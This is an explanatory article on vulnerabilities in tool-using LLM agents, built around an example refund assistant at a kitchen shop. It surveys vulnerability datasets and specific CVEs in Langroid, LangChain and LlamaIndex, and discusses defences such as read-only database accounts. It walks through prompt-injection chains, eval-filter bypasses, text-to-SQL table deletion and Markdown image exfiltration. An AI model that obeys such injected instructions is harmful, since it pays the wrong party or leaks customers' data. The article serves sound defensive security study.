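# Vulnerabilities in LLM systems that run tools or ask people for approval, and how they are diagnosed and repaired

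## How an LLM system turns text into actions

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes text and produces a likely continuation, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It can do nothing else on its own. To use it for office work, programming and customer service, companies connect it to ordinary software that gives it documents, reads its output and performs operations for it, such as searching a database, sending an email or paying out money. The functions this software offers the model are called tools. An agent is a program in which an LLM repeatedly chooses an action, and the software carries it out and returns the result to the model.

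An LLM system that runs tools or asks people for approval passes text between a model, program code, outside services and people, and some of that text comes from strangers. An attacker who controls a small part of it can sometimes make the system run code, disclose a record or move money. This happens in three places: where the model's output reaches code, a database or a screen; where a tool's result reaches the model; and where a request reaches a person who has to approve it. According to *Toward Secure LLM Agents* (Ling, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 247 papers, a text-only system that fails produces bad text, whereas an agent has delegated authority, so its failures can be unauthorized actions, leaked data or corrupted records. The research is recent. The survey covers 3 papers from 2023, 42 from 2024, 121 from 2025 and 81 from the first four months of 2026.

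### The agent cycle

The application first joins several pieces of text into one input, the context. It contains the developer's instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools, the user's request and any documents the application has retrieved. The tool descriptions are text like the rest, although they look like configuration. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* explains that the company's software inserts them into the system message in a syntax the model was trained on.

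The model then generates either prose or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a function and supplies its arguments. In OpenAI's example, a question about the weather in Paris leads to a call to a weather function with "Paris" as the location. Nothing has happened outside the model yet. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains in its documentation, *How tool use works*, that the model never runs anything itself and only makes requests that other code may carry out.

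Ordinary code reads the function name and arguments from the model's output, finds the matching function and runs it with whatever access rights the developer gave that function. It then adds the result to the context and sends the whole conversation, including the tool call, back to the model. The model generates another call or a final answer, and the program repeats these steps until the model makes no more calls or the program reaches a limit. Anthropic's format puts tool results in a message with the user role, while OpenAI's older chat format gives them a separate role. In both formats, the results become part of the text from which the model generates its next step.

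Anthropic runs web search and a few other tools on its own servers. The application usually receives the call and its result together, so a developer has less opportunity to inspect each action beforehand than with functions that the application runs itself.

Some actions need a person's approval before they run. The application pauses for that approval only if a developer builds the pause into its code, between the model's tool call and the function that would execute it. Anthropic supplies a program that runs the cycle automatically, but its documentation, *Tool runner (SDK)*, directs developers who need human approval to write the cycle by hand. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which agents discover and call tools offered by outside servers, recommends human approval but does not require it. According to the July 2026 edition of Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026),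 there "should" always be a person able to deny a tool call, and applications "should" show the inputs before they send them. In a technical standard, "should" allows exceptions, and the protocol prescribes no particular interface. However, applications "must" treat a server's annotations about how its tools behave as untrusted unless they trust the server.

Sources use the word "loop" in three ways. Ling and colleagues describe a model embedded in a loop of planning and acting. Anthropic's documentation calls the round trip of tool calls and results the "agentic loop", and the MCP standard uses "in the loop" to describe a human. Below, "agent cycle" means the repeated exchange between model and tools, and "approval" means a person's decision to allow or refuse an action. An "LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability" is a software flaw that an attacker can exploit only if the model acts.

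### A refund assistant

Suppose a shop that sells kitchen equipment uses an LLM assistant for its customer mail. The assistant can read the inbox, look up orders in a database and prepare refunds, but the payment code runs only after a clerk presses a button in an approval dialog. The clerk asks the assistant to deal with the new messages. One is from a customer who says that the £38 kettle in order 4417 arrived broken.

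The model generates a call to read the inbox, and the application puts the customer's message into the context. The model generates a second call with the order number, and the application turns that call into a database query. The database returns the order record, with the price, the delivery status and a delivery note that the customer typed at checkout. The model then generates a refund request with an amount, a destination account and a short reason. The application shows the request to the clerk, who approves it, and the payment code sends £38.

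A trust boundary is a point where text passes from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one, and where something should check it. The refund assistant has six trust boundaries.

| Where the text crosses | Who controls the text there | What happens on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Tool descriptions into the context | The shop's developers, or the operator of an outside tool server | The model selects tools by them |
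| Email into the context | The customer, or anyone who knows the shop's address | The model reads it alongside the shop's instructions |
| Tool call into the orders database | The model, under the influence of everything in its context, the email included | Code builds a query and the database runs it |
| Order record into the context | The shop for price and status, the customer for the name and delivery note | The model reads it as the answer to its query |
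| Refund request onto the clerk's screen | The model, under the same influence | A browser renders it and the clerk judges it |
| Approved request into the payment code | The clerk for the yes or no, the model for the amount, account and order | The code moves money |

The component that delivers a piece of text may not have chosen its words. The shop owns and trusts the database that holds the order record, but one field contains words that a stranger chose, perhaps weeks earlier. Similarly, the model wrote the tool calls, but if the email steered the model, the customer is partly their author.

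Security analysts call the place where attacker-controlled data enters a system the source, and the operation where that data can do harm the sink. In the shop, the email body and the delivery note are sources. The database query, the display of text as HTML (the markup language of web pages) on the clerk's screen, and the payment are sinks. An exploit chain is the sequence of steps from the attacker's input to the harmful operation. In one possible chain, the order lookup brings the attacker's text from the delivery note into the context, the model produces a refund request with the wrong account, the clerk approves it after a glance, and the payment is made. Such chains are hard to find by inspecting components one at a time, because every component could be working as its developer intended.

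People use three public schemes to describe flaws of this kind in published software. A CVE identifier (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) names one vulnerability. The CWE catalogue (Common Weakness Enumeration) lists types of weakness, so many CVEs can share one entry. The CVSS score (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) rates severity from 0 to 10. A high score means an attack could do serious damage, but it does not show whether anyone has attempted one.

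### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

If an email reporting a broken kettle also tells the assistant where to send the money, the report is data, but the sentence addressed to the assistant is an attempt to give an instruction. An attack that uses such a sentence is called prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues against comparing it with SQL injection, an old weakness in programs that use databases. Many developers make that comparison at first and expect a similar fix.

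SQL is the language programs use to query databases. Suppose the shop's search form pastes whatever a visitor types as an order number straight into the text of a query. A visitor can type a fragment of SQL instead, and the database will run it as part of the command. A parameterised query prevents this. The program supplies the command with an empty slot and passes the value separately, and the database treats whatever arrives in the slot as a value, whatever characters it contains.

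An LLM has no such slot, because the system prompt, the clerk's request and the customer's email all reach it as one sequence of tokens, from which it predicts the next token. Developers can put markers around the email, but the markers are part of the same input. They can also train the model to give the system prompt more weight, but this only changes the probabilities of its outputs. NIST (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, makes the same diagnosis: generative models combine the channels for data and instructions. The diagnosis had not changed by June 2026, when the security researcher Ariel Fogel called prompt injection an unsolved architectural problem in a talk reported by Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026).

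These three agree because they rely on the same argument about how LLMs work, so they should not be counted as separate findings. The argument does not prove that every defence must fail. David C writes only that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. He accepts that marking off external content makes attacks harder, but he is more critical of filters that look for known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

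Even with better markers, the email would still have to influence what the assistant does. The customer's message has to determine which order the assistant looks up and whether a refund is due, so a model that ignored it would be safe but useless. Honest and dishonest complaints both push the assistant towards a refund. The shop wants the email to affect some of the assistant's choices and not others, but nothing in the form of the text shows which ones.

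### Direct and indirect prompt injection

The two forms of the attack differ in who carries it out. In direct prompt injection, as NIST defines it, the attacker is the system's main user and types instructions that compete with the developer's more trusted ones. An example is a clerk who persuades the refund assistant to exceed the shop's refund limit. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who doesn't use the system but controls something the model will read while working for someone else, such as the customer's email or delivery note. The main user is often the victim and may see nothing unusual.

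*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection. An application that fetches web pages or documents also fetches any instructions planted in them, so the attacker can be someone other than the person writing the prompt. Earlier research, the paper observed, had assumed they were the same person. The planted text can sit on a public page until a search retrieves it, arrive by email, or be pasted in by a user who unknowingly copied it from the attacker's site. When the group tested the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, text hidden from the user on an open web page affected the model.

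They also foresaw a system close to the refund assistant, a personal assistant that reads email, has access to private data and can send messages. Instructions in one incoming email could make it forward the data, or send copies of the instructions to other people's assistants, spreading like a computer worm. The group demonstrated attacks on Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on applications they had built on GPT-4. These demonstrations showed that the attack was possible on the systems of early 2023, but did not measure how often it succeeds.

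NIST sorts the possible damage by the attacker's goal. An injected email could make the shop's assistant pay the wrong person, reveal another customer's order, or stop using the database because the email contains an instruction forbidding lookups. OWASP, which publishes widely used rankings of software risks, still ranks prompt injection first for LLM applications, although few actual incidents have been recorded, according to the headline of Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

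### The confused deputy

Misleading a model matters mainly when the model can do things that the person misleading it cannot. The shop's assistant can open the order database and send payments, which the customer cannot do directly. An attacker who misleads the assistant can use that access.

Norm Hardy described the general problem in *The Confused Deputy* in 1988. A company that sold computer time had a compiler (a program that translates source code) in a system directory. Administrators had given the compiler permission to write to that directory so that it could record statistics about its use. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so the billing information was lost.

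Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the administrators and the user who ran it, which it had no way to keep separate. He found problems with each of the obvious repairs. Checking for the billing file's name, for instance, would miss other sensitive files, and banning the whole directory would block legitimate uses. He proposed using a capability instead, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would use only that one. A user without rights to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

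The refund assistant is a deputy of the same kind. The shop gives it database access and a refund function, but some of the text that directs their use comes from the customer. If the email steers the model into preparing a refund for a stranger's order, the payment code receives a well-formed request from a program authorized to make it. David C calls LLMs "inherently confusable" deputies. He thinks developers can fix the classical problem but can only reduce this one, and he advises them to consider the worst that could happen if an attacker controlled the tools directly.

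Developers can still choose which arguments the model supplies. OpenAI advises them not to make the model fill in arguments that the application already knows. In its example, if the order is already known, the refund function should take no order number from the model, and the code should supply it. OpenAI recommends this to make the model's task easier, but it is also close to Hardy's remedy. Suppose the clerk opens order 4417 before the assistant starts, and the code takes the order, the price and the original payment card from the shop's own records. A lying customer might still get an undeserved £38 for the kettle, but no wording in the email could send the money to another account or apply the refund to someone else's order.

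## Which vulnerabilities depend on the model, and how common they are

Some flaws in a system like the refund assistant don't depend on the LLM. Suppose customers can attach photographs of broken goods, and the image library that opens them has a bug that lets a malformed file run code on the shop's server. An attacker could exploit that bug even if the shop replaced the assistant with a clerk. Now suppose the application pastes the order number from the model's tool call straight into a database query. To exploit this bug, an attacker has to get the model to write something other than an order number, so the exploit depends partly on the model's behaviour.

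Published vulnerability records do not separate these two kinds of flaw, so anyone who wants to know how much risk the model itself adds has to separate them first.

### When a flaw counts as LLM-in-the-loop

LiLCVE, a 2026 dataset of published flaws in LLM software, classifies a flaw as an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability if the attack requires the model to generate an artifact such as code or a query, choose an action, or produce output that later code consumes. If an attacker can exploit a flaw in the same software without any of this, it is an LLM-ecosystem vulnerability. The shop's order-number bug is therefore an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability, while the image bug is an LLM-ecosystem vulnerability.

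Langroid is a Python framework for building LLM applications. According to *CVE-2025-46725 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, one of Langroid's agents passed a calculation from its query plan to a function that evaluates text as code, so an attacker might get the agent to run commands on the host computer. This flaw counts as LLM-in-the-loop because the model writes the query plan, and an attack works only if the model writes the attacker's commands into it.

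The other flaw was in Transformers, a library for loading and running models. It comes from Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share models and applications. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers Trax Model Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2024) describes how the library rebuilt objects from a model file, a step called deserialization, without properly checking the data. A malicious file could therefore run code on the computer of anyone who opened it. The attack doesn't need the model to generate any output, so this flaw, CVE-2024-11394, is an ecosystem vulnerability.

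Both flaws let an attacker run code and have high severity scores (8.1 from GitHub for Langroid, 8.8 for Transformers). The weakness catalogue does little to help distinguish them, because the Langroid entry's label, CWE-94 (code injection), also covers programs that contain no model. Someone has to read each record to work out what the attack requires.

### The 41 flaws in LiLCVE

The LiLCVE team started with 230 software components, taken mainly from Huntr, a bug-bounty platform for AI software. From 2,888 vulnerability records, five reviewers selected 116 relevant flaws. They classified 41 as LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities, which depend on the model, and 75 as LLM-ecosystem vulnerabilities. The model-dependent flaws therefore make up 35% of the relevant flaws but only 1.4% of the 2,888 records.

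The team divided the 41 flaws into five categories, C1 to C5, which contain 20, 7, 7, 4 and 3 flaws respectively. The categories include generated queries that a database executes, actions that an agent takes, and model output that a screen renders. By weakness type, 65.9% of the flaws involve injection or execution, where text that should be treated as data runs as a command. The smaller categories contain too few flaws for meaningful percentages.

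The team also found these flaws to be unusually severe. Of the 41, 21 (51.2%) have critical CVSS ratings, meaning 9.0 or higher. That share is higher than among ecosystem flaws or conventional software flaws, but the size of the gap is uncertain because the paper's abstract and body disagree. The abstract gives gaps of 15.5 and 30.3 percentage points respectively, while the body gives 28.8 and 35.1. The critical share among ecosystem flaws would therefore be about 36% by the abstract and 22% by the body. The group of 41 is also small enough that changing a single rating would move its critical share by 2.4 points.

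GitHub and NIST rated the Langroid flaw differently. GitHub gave it 8.1, which is high, while NIST gave it 9.8, which is critical, according to Enginsight's *CVE-2025-46725*, a page that collects scores from several bodies. They used different versions of the scoring scheme, and GitHub's score also reflects that nobody had reported an exploit. Both rated the attack as low in complexity, although it succeeds only if the model writes what the attacker wants. Neither version has a field for how often a model obeys an injected instruction.

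The severity comparison may partly reflect the types of flaw in each group, because weaknesses that let an attacker run code score high wherever they occur. *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications* (Shen, Dai and colleagues, 2025) analysed 221 flaws in 50 agent applications and calculated an average severity score for each type. Code injection averaged 9.24 and SQL injection 8.70, against 6.73 for cross-site scripting, in which a malicious script runs in someone's browser. These averages cover flaws with and without a model in the chain. About two thirds of the LiLCVE flaws involve injection or execution, so we would expect many critical ratings among them even if the model added nothing to the severity. Comparing model-dependent code injection with ordinary code injection would show whether the model adds anything, but the LiLCVE team compares whole groups.

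### How a wider definition changes the count

The first version of the LiLCVE paper, from May 2026, counted 205 LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities in the same 2,888 records, five times as many as the revised version. It used a looser definition that also included cases where the model is the target of the attack. Those were the most common kind, and cases where the model is the source of the attack were the rarest.

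Under the wider definition, the most common weakness type in that version was code injection, with 31 flaws. Deserialization of untrusted data, the type to which the Transformers flaw belongs, came second with 19. Another 17 were path traversal flaws, which let an attacker reach files outside the permitted folder, and 10 let an attacker exhaust the system's resources. Flaws of these types can do serious damage to a company that runs models, but many of them can be exploited without any output from the model.

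The revision also changed the severity figures. Under the wider definition, 23.4% of the flaws were critical, less than half the share under the narrower one. The revised paper's two groups contain 116 flaws in total, so at least 89 of the original 205 are in neither group.

Both definitions are valid, but they serve different purposes. An administrator who runs a model server needs to patch all 205 flaws. The narrower count is the relevant one for a developer who wants to know which attacks become possible when a model's output starts to control code, because the wider count includes kinds of flaws that software had long before LLMs.

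### Counts from other collections

Other studies have used different criteria for which flaws to include. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined 529 flaws in 77 open-source projects for building and running LLM systems. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (Ma, Quan and colleagues, 2025) introduced LLMSCBench, a dataset that includes 1,229 known flaws in the libraries that LLM applications use. The LiLCVE team later applied its own test to those flaws and found that 11 depended on the model.

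| Collection | Flaws or records examined | Narrow count | Wider count |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiLCVE | 2,888 records for 230 components | 41 (1.4%) need the model to act | 205 (7.1%) in the first version, with the model also as target |
| Shen and colleagues | 221 flaws in 50 agent applications | 52 (23.5%) come from unfiltered model output used as tool arguments | 82 (37.1%) are "agent-specific" |
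| Wang and colleagues | 529 flaws in 77 projects | 24 (4.5%) come from unvalidated model output | 98 (18.5%) are "LLM-specific" |
| LLMSCBench | 1,229 flaws in libraries | 11 (0.9%) need the model to act | none |

Much of the spread in the narrow counts comes from where each team looked. For LLMSCBench, Ma and colleagues collected 3,859 applications from Hugging Face and listed the libraries that each one names, along with the libraries that those depend on. They then matched the resulting 8,862 libraries against public vulnerability databases. Pillow, which processes images, had the most critical flaws, with 36. LangChain, a framework for LLM applications, had 24, and PaddlePaddle, a deep-learning framework, had 20. Code that decodes an image file usually has no LLM output to mishandle, so a share near 1% is about what one would expect. That share is a fair estimate of how many of a developer's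 library alerts will concern the model's behaviour, but it is a poor measure of the risks of agents.

Ma and colleagues found 50 risk issues in the applications themselves by searching user discussions and checking the results by hand. Four of these concerned prompt injection or manipulation, a larger share than in the libraries, but the sample is small and depends on which problems users discussed.

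The agent applications are closest to the refund assistant because they run tools. Shen and colleagues chose the 50 with the most stars on GitHub and sorted their flaws into 14 types. The most common were code injection (48), path traversal (39) and faulty authentication or authorization (35). They then traced each flaw to a part of the application and a root cause. The user interface accounted for 95 flaws, with causes much like those in other software. The tools accounted for 68. In 52 of these, the application passed the model's output to a tool as arguments without adequate filtering, which was the most common root cause in the study. In another 15 tool flaws, text from the user reached the tool directly.

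Their root causes can also be used for a count closer to the LiLCVE test. Besides the 52 tool flaws, seven were triggered when the code that parses the model's output received particular outputs, and three when a browser ran a malicious script the model had generated, for a total of 62 flaws, or 28% of the full set. The other 20 "agent-specific" flaws involve prompts, model settings or the retrieval of outside documents, and not all of them need the model to act. In one, a LangChain component imported every page listed in a website's sitemap. An attacker who controlled the sitemap could list an address on the victim's internal network, and the component would fetch the page and store it. Shen and colleagues count this flaw as agent-specific because ordinary applications have no such retrieval component. By the LiLCVE test it looks like an ecosystem flaw, since the component fetches the page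 before any model reads it.

The "LLM-specific" group of Wang and colleagues is broader still. More than half of its flaws (54) are mistakes in handling model files, prompt templates and datasets, including 28 cases of unsafe deserialization while loading a model. The Transformers flaw would therefore count as LLM-specific in their scheme, though not as LLM-in-the-loop in LiLCVE's. Of the 24 flaws that come from unvalidated model output, 11 lead to code or command injection, five to SQL injection, four to file manipulation and three to cross-site scripting, and one lets an attacker make the server send requests to addresses the attacker chooses.

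Such sorting involves judgement, even within one team. When two of the researchers in that study independently labelled a tenth of the flaws, their agreement was 0.65, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They clarified the guidelines, labelled another tenth and reached 0.91. A group with different guidelines could be just as consistent and still arrive at a different total.

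Given these differences, the counts are compatible. Roughly a quarter of published flaws in popular agent applications depend on what the model produces, compared with less than 5% across the wider range of software that LLM systems rely on.

### Are these ordinary input-validation bugs?

A sceptical security engineer might object that none of this is new. Programmers have known for decades not to run untrusted text as code or paste it into a query. On this view, the Langroid developers made a familiar mistake, and it hardly matters that the text came from a model.

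The objection is right for many of these flaws. In the shop's order-number bug, the application expects a number. Rejecting anything else, or passing the value through a parameterised query, fixes the bug wherever the text came from. The developer only has to treat the model's output like any other untrusted input.

The objection is weaker when the application is meant to run what the model writes. LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting LLMs to data, has a component that turns an English question into SQL and runs it. Shen and colleagues use this component to illustrate CVE-2024-23751. An attacker tells the model in English to disregard its instructions and delete a table, the model writes the SQL command, and the database runs it. The attacker's input contains no SQL, so a filter that searches user input for SQL finds nothing. A parameterised query doesn't help either, because the model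 writes the whole command.

The developer can still inspect the SQL before it runs. But users may ask the component anything about the data, so the developer has to decide which of many possible queries are legitimate. Forbidding deletions is easy. It is harder to recognise a query that reads a record the user should not see, because its syntax may look the same as that of a permitted query. The developer then has to check who is asking as well as what the query looks like.

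Input validation is even harder for MetaGPT, an agent application that writes and tests software, because nobody has fully defined what valid input is for such a tool. A user may legitimately ask it for a program that cleans up old files, and testing that program means deleting files. When someone reported MetaGPT's ability to run generated code as a vulnerability, its developers answered that there is "always a tradeoff between security and functionality", according to Shen and colleagues.

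Some maintainers go further and deny that they are responsible for fixing such flaws. A developer of Langflow, a tool for building LLM workflows, replied to a report of code execution that administrators must be aware of the danger and not let clients run code. The LlamaIndex maintainers similarly expect that exploits will always exist in text-to-SQL, and said that developers who build on the feature have to understand the risks. These maintainers think no validation could remove the flaw, which is nearly the reverse of the sceptic's objection that competent validation would.

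The weakness at the sink, the point where the system uses the model's output, is an old one, and old remedies work whenever the model supplies only a value of a known form. They fall short when the model writes the command and the product must run it to do its job. Flaws of this second kind are a distinct problem, even though they have the same CWE numbers as bugs from the 1990s.

### What the public records miss

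Maintainers' policies also affect how many vulnerabilities are counted. Under the LlamaIndex project's security policy, SQL vulnerabilities are generally not eligible for a bounty or a CVE. Researchers therefore have less reason to report them, and datasets built from CVE records may omit them. As a result, flaws in the most open-ended tools, where the model matters most, are probably under-reported.

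Huntr, a bug bounty platform, supplied 348 of the 529 flaws that Wang and colleagues studied and most of the LiLCVE components, so the two collections are not independent samples. Bounty hunters also have reason to prefer flaws that are severe and easy to demonstrate, such as those that let an attacker run a command on a server. That would increase the shares of execution flaws and critical ratings. Shen and colleagues also searched GitHub discussions for flaws that developers had fixed without publishing a CVE, but their search relied on words such as "security" and "vulnerability", so it could have missed flaws described in other terms.

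The records also contain errors. Shen and colleagues reclassified all 221 flaws by hand because the official labels overlapped and were sometimes wrong or missing. They found, for example, that CVE-2024-23752 was filed under missing authorization when it was code injection.

All these collections draw on software whose flaws people can report publicly, most of it open source. A refund assistant that a shop builds for its own use is unlikely to have a CVE entry, even if it has flaws. Some attacks also don't involve a faulty line of code that someone could report. A count of software flaws will probably miss the delivery-note attack on the refund assistant, for example, because it is unclear whose product the CVE would name.

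A count of flaws also doesn't measure how many systems have them. Wang and colleagues examined 63,243 publicly reachable LLM services and found that 45.6% had at least one known flaw that an attacker could exploit remotely. A few popular projects, including Ollama, Open WebUI and Dify, accounted for over 90% of the vulnerable services, so one flaw in widely used software can expose more systems than dozens in obscure projects. The 45.6% covers flaws of every kind, including those that don't depend on the model.

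## Model output that is executed, queried or displayed

In model-dependent flaws, ordinary code passes the model's output to a sink without an adequate check. Both the sink and the missing check vary. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026), which introduced LiLCVE, separates output that a program runs as code, a database runs as a query, a screen displays or a parser processes. Its fifth category covers privileged actions that the model takes through tools.

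Earlier studies had each examined a single path. *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Castro and colleagues, 2023) examined SQL injection through prompts. *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) examined remote code execution, in which an attacker runs code on someone else's machine. According to Ma and colleagues, the definition in the 2024 study served to detect one pattern of exploitation and was not intended as a general test for vulnerabilities.

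The form of the output largely determines what an attacker can do with it. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on OpenClaw, a widely used personal AI assistant, in which the attacker sends a message containing an operating system command. If the model turns the message into a tool call, OpenClaw runs the command and the computer's password file leaks, but if the model only mentions the command in a sentence, no code runs it. The paper therefore sorts model output into natural language, structured formats such as JSON, and executable material such as code, SQL and system commands.

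They also grade how much of the input survives in the output, on five levels from word-for-word copying to no trace. A model that reduces a product review to a score of 4 is near the "no trace" end. If the refund assistant could only answer yes or no when asked whether a message is a complaint, a dishonest customer could still change the answer, but could not get a database query or an account number into the output. When the model writes free text or code, its output can include the attacker's own words.

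### Code and expressions

A flaw in Langroid, CVE-2025-46725, allowed a feature for answering questions to be used to run code. Suppose the kitchen shop has loaded thousands of product reviews into a Langroid application, and someone asks for the average rating of kettles under £50. No single review contains the answer, so the program has to select the right reviews and calculate the average.

Langroid's documentation page *lance_rag_task* describes a system of three agents for such questions. A planner receives the list of fields in the document collection and writes a query plan, LanceDocChatAgent works with the documents, and a critic comments on the plan and the result. According to Langroid's description of the planner, a plan contains the original question, a possibly rephrased version for searching, a filter if one is needed, and an optional calculation. For the kettles, the filter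 would select the products and prices, and the calculation would average the ratings. The model writes that calculation as a line of text for pandas, a Python library for tables.

The planner's tool passes the plan to the document agent. If the plan includes a calculation, the agent returns a final answer directly, according to Langroid's documentation; otherwise, it returns the rephrased question for the model to handle. The calculation goes to a function named compute_from_docs. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1531* (2026), an advisory in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, traces the flaw to this function, which evaluates the line of text as code. The advisory calls the operation "pandas eval()", but the code shown in a later advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2581* (2026), uses Python's built-in eval function. The difference matters because the built-in function will run any Python expression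 with whatever access the application has to the computer.

The developers expected the planner to write an average or a count, but versions before 0.53.15 did not check that it had. An attacker only had to get the planner to write a different expression. The critic was a poor safeguard because it is also an LLM, and the text that misled the planner could mislead it too. It also comments on a result only after the calculation has run.

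Since version 0.53.15, Langroid has checked the expression before evaluating it. According to Langroid's documentation, the program parses the expression into a syntax tree, which represents its grammatical structure, and allows only table operations from an approved list. The check is on by default, but developers can turn it off in environments they trust. According to the NVD record of May 2025, the fix addresses "the most common attack vectors", and the developers added warnings about the risk to the documentation.

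The same protection covers TableChatAgent, a Langroid component that answers questions about a table. In February 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-25481* (2026) reported a way to bypass it. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-25481*, one checking function returned a value on invalid input instead of raising an error, and the filter did not block access to Python's internal attributes. An attacker could therefore combine approved table operations to regain unrestricted evaluation. Langroid's developers blocked this bypass in version 0.59.32.

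Another advisory, OSV's *CVE-2026-54769* (2026), followed in July 2026 with the maximum severity of 10.0. It concerns versions before 0.65.2 in which a developer has switched the check off, whereas the February flaw was a bypass of the check. Both happened because the sink remained a function that can run almost anything. Ma and colleagues suggest that flaws in this category are comparatively easy to locate, since a call to eval or a similar function is usually explicit. Langroid's developers knew which line was dangerous but had difficulty listing the expressions it should accept.

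### Database queries

GraphCypherQAChain is a LangChain component that answers questions about a graph database, which stores records as nodes and the links between them as relationships. The model translates a user's English question into Cypher, a query language for such databases. The component then runs the query on the database, and the model turns the result into an answer.

NVD's *CVE-2024-8309 Detail* records that an attacker could use prompt injection against this component in LangChain 0.2.5 to create, change or delete nodes and relationships. The attacker could also extract data, delete everything, or reach other customers' records if several customers shared one database. The entry lists this as SQL injection, although the queries are in Cypher. As with the LlamaIndex component, the model writes the whole command, and nothing checks whether the person asking is allowed to perform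 that operation.

Organisations disagree widely about how serious this vulnerability is. *CVE-2024-8309* (2024) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, scores it 9.8 (critical), while OSV's *CVE-2024-8309* (2024) scores it 4.9 (medium). The lower score is for a complex attack that requires local access and does limited damage, even though the accompanying description includes the deletion of all data.

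Red Hat's *CVE-2024-8309* rates the impact as low for two reasons. The component's documentation instructs developers to use role-based access control, which limits each database account to the operations its role allows, and the attacker needs a service that accepts questions from users. The rating is reasonable for developers who followed that instruction, because a query that deletes every node fails if the account can only read. If a developer connected the component with an administrator's account, the same query succeeds, and 9.8 is a more accurate score. The severity depends on a setting outside the vulnerable component, so no single score is accurate for all installations.

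### Filtering the words or restricting the database

The refund assistant's original query needed only an order number, so the developers could protect it by parameterising it. But a clerk might also ask how many kettles arrived broken in March, or which delivery notes mention a neighbour. The developers cannot write a query in advance for every such question, so they let the model write the SQL. The model's context also includes a customer's email, which contains an instruction to change an order or look up another customer's address.

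One defence is to search the query for forbidden words before the database runs it, but this can also block legitimate queries. A filter might forbid "drop", which removes a table in SQL. It would then reject the clerk's search for customer notes asking the driver to drop the parcel at number 12, even though "drop" is only search text there. Ma and colleagues saw the same mistake in an automatically generated patch for LlamaIndex, which blocked harmless queries that contained names such as "attach".

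The filter also lets harmful queries through. Databases often provide several ways to do the same thing, and the developer has to think of all of them. Even a filter that blocked every word for changing data would not protect the other customer's address, because the query that reads it can look just like a permitted one.

The alternative is to restrict what the database will do. The shop can give the assistant an account that can read orders but not change them. The model can still write a command that deletes a table, but the database will reject it. Because the database checks permission for the operation itself, the developer no longer has to predict how an attacker might phrase the command.

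Read access needs limits as well. The shop could restrict the account to a view, a virtual table that shows only part of the stored data. While the clerk handles one customer's message, the view would contain only that customer's orders. The application would identify the customer from the shop's own records, not from the model. A misled model could still write a useless query or produce a wrong answer, but it could not fetch another customer's address.

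This protection also blocks some legitimate queries, such as the clerk's question about all the kettles in March, which would fail against a view of one customer's orders. The shop could provide a second view for such questions, without names and addresses, but would have to decide which view each task needs. It would also need to limit how long queries run, because even a read-only query can keep the database busy for hours. Restricting the sink therefore requires the developers to specify what the assistant is for, which they can put off if they use a word filter.

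Langroid's check on syntax trees falls between the two approaches. It examines the structure of an expression, so a harmless word inside a piece of text need not trigger it. But it still relies on predicting from the expression what eval would do, and a harmful expression that passes the check runs with eval's full capabilities. Running the calculation in a process without access to files or the network would be closer to the read-only database account.

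### HTML and Markdown on a screen

Permission to read creates a further problem when the assistant displays what it has read. Many chat applications have the model write Markdown, a notation for headings, links and images, and then convert it into HTML for the browser. Others display HTML from the model directly. In both cases, the browser follows instructions in the page, some of which the model may have copied from an attacker.

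The older danger is cross-site scripting. The refund assistant writes a short reason for each refund, and the application places it on the clerk's approval page. If the application inserts a reason containing a script unchanged, the browser runs the script as part of the shop's own page, where it could press the approval button without the clerk. The application can prevent this by removing or neutralising active content before displaying the reason. Ma and colleagues describe a flaw of this type in ChuanhuChatGPT, a chat interface configured to display the model's HTML without that step.

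Removing scripts does not stop data from leaving through an ordinary link. A web address can carry extra text after the site's name, and the site's server receives that text with the request. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) explains how attackers use instructions that make the LLM look up private data and write it into the address of a Markdown link. When the user clicks the link, the data reaches the attacker's server. An image can remove the need for a click, because browsers normally fetch images as soon as they display a page.

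In the shop, a malicious email could contain instructions for the assistant to add an image to its summary of the day's messages, with another customer's address in the image's URL. When the clerk opens the summary, the browser requests the image from the attacker's server, which logs the customer's address. This attack runs no script and changes no order, so a database account that can read all orders but change none would not prevent it.

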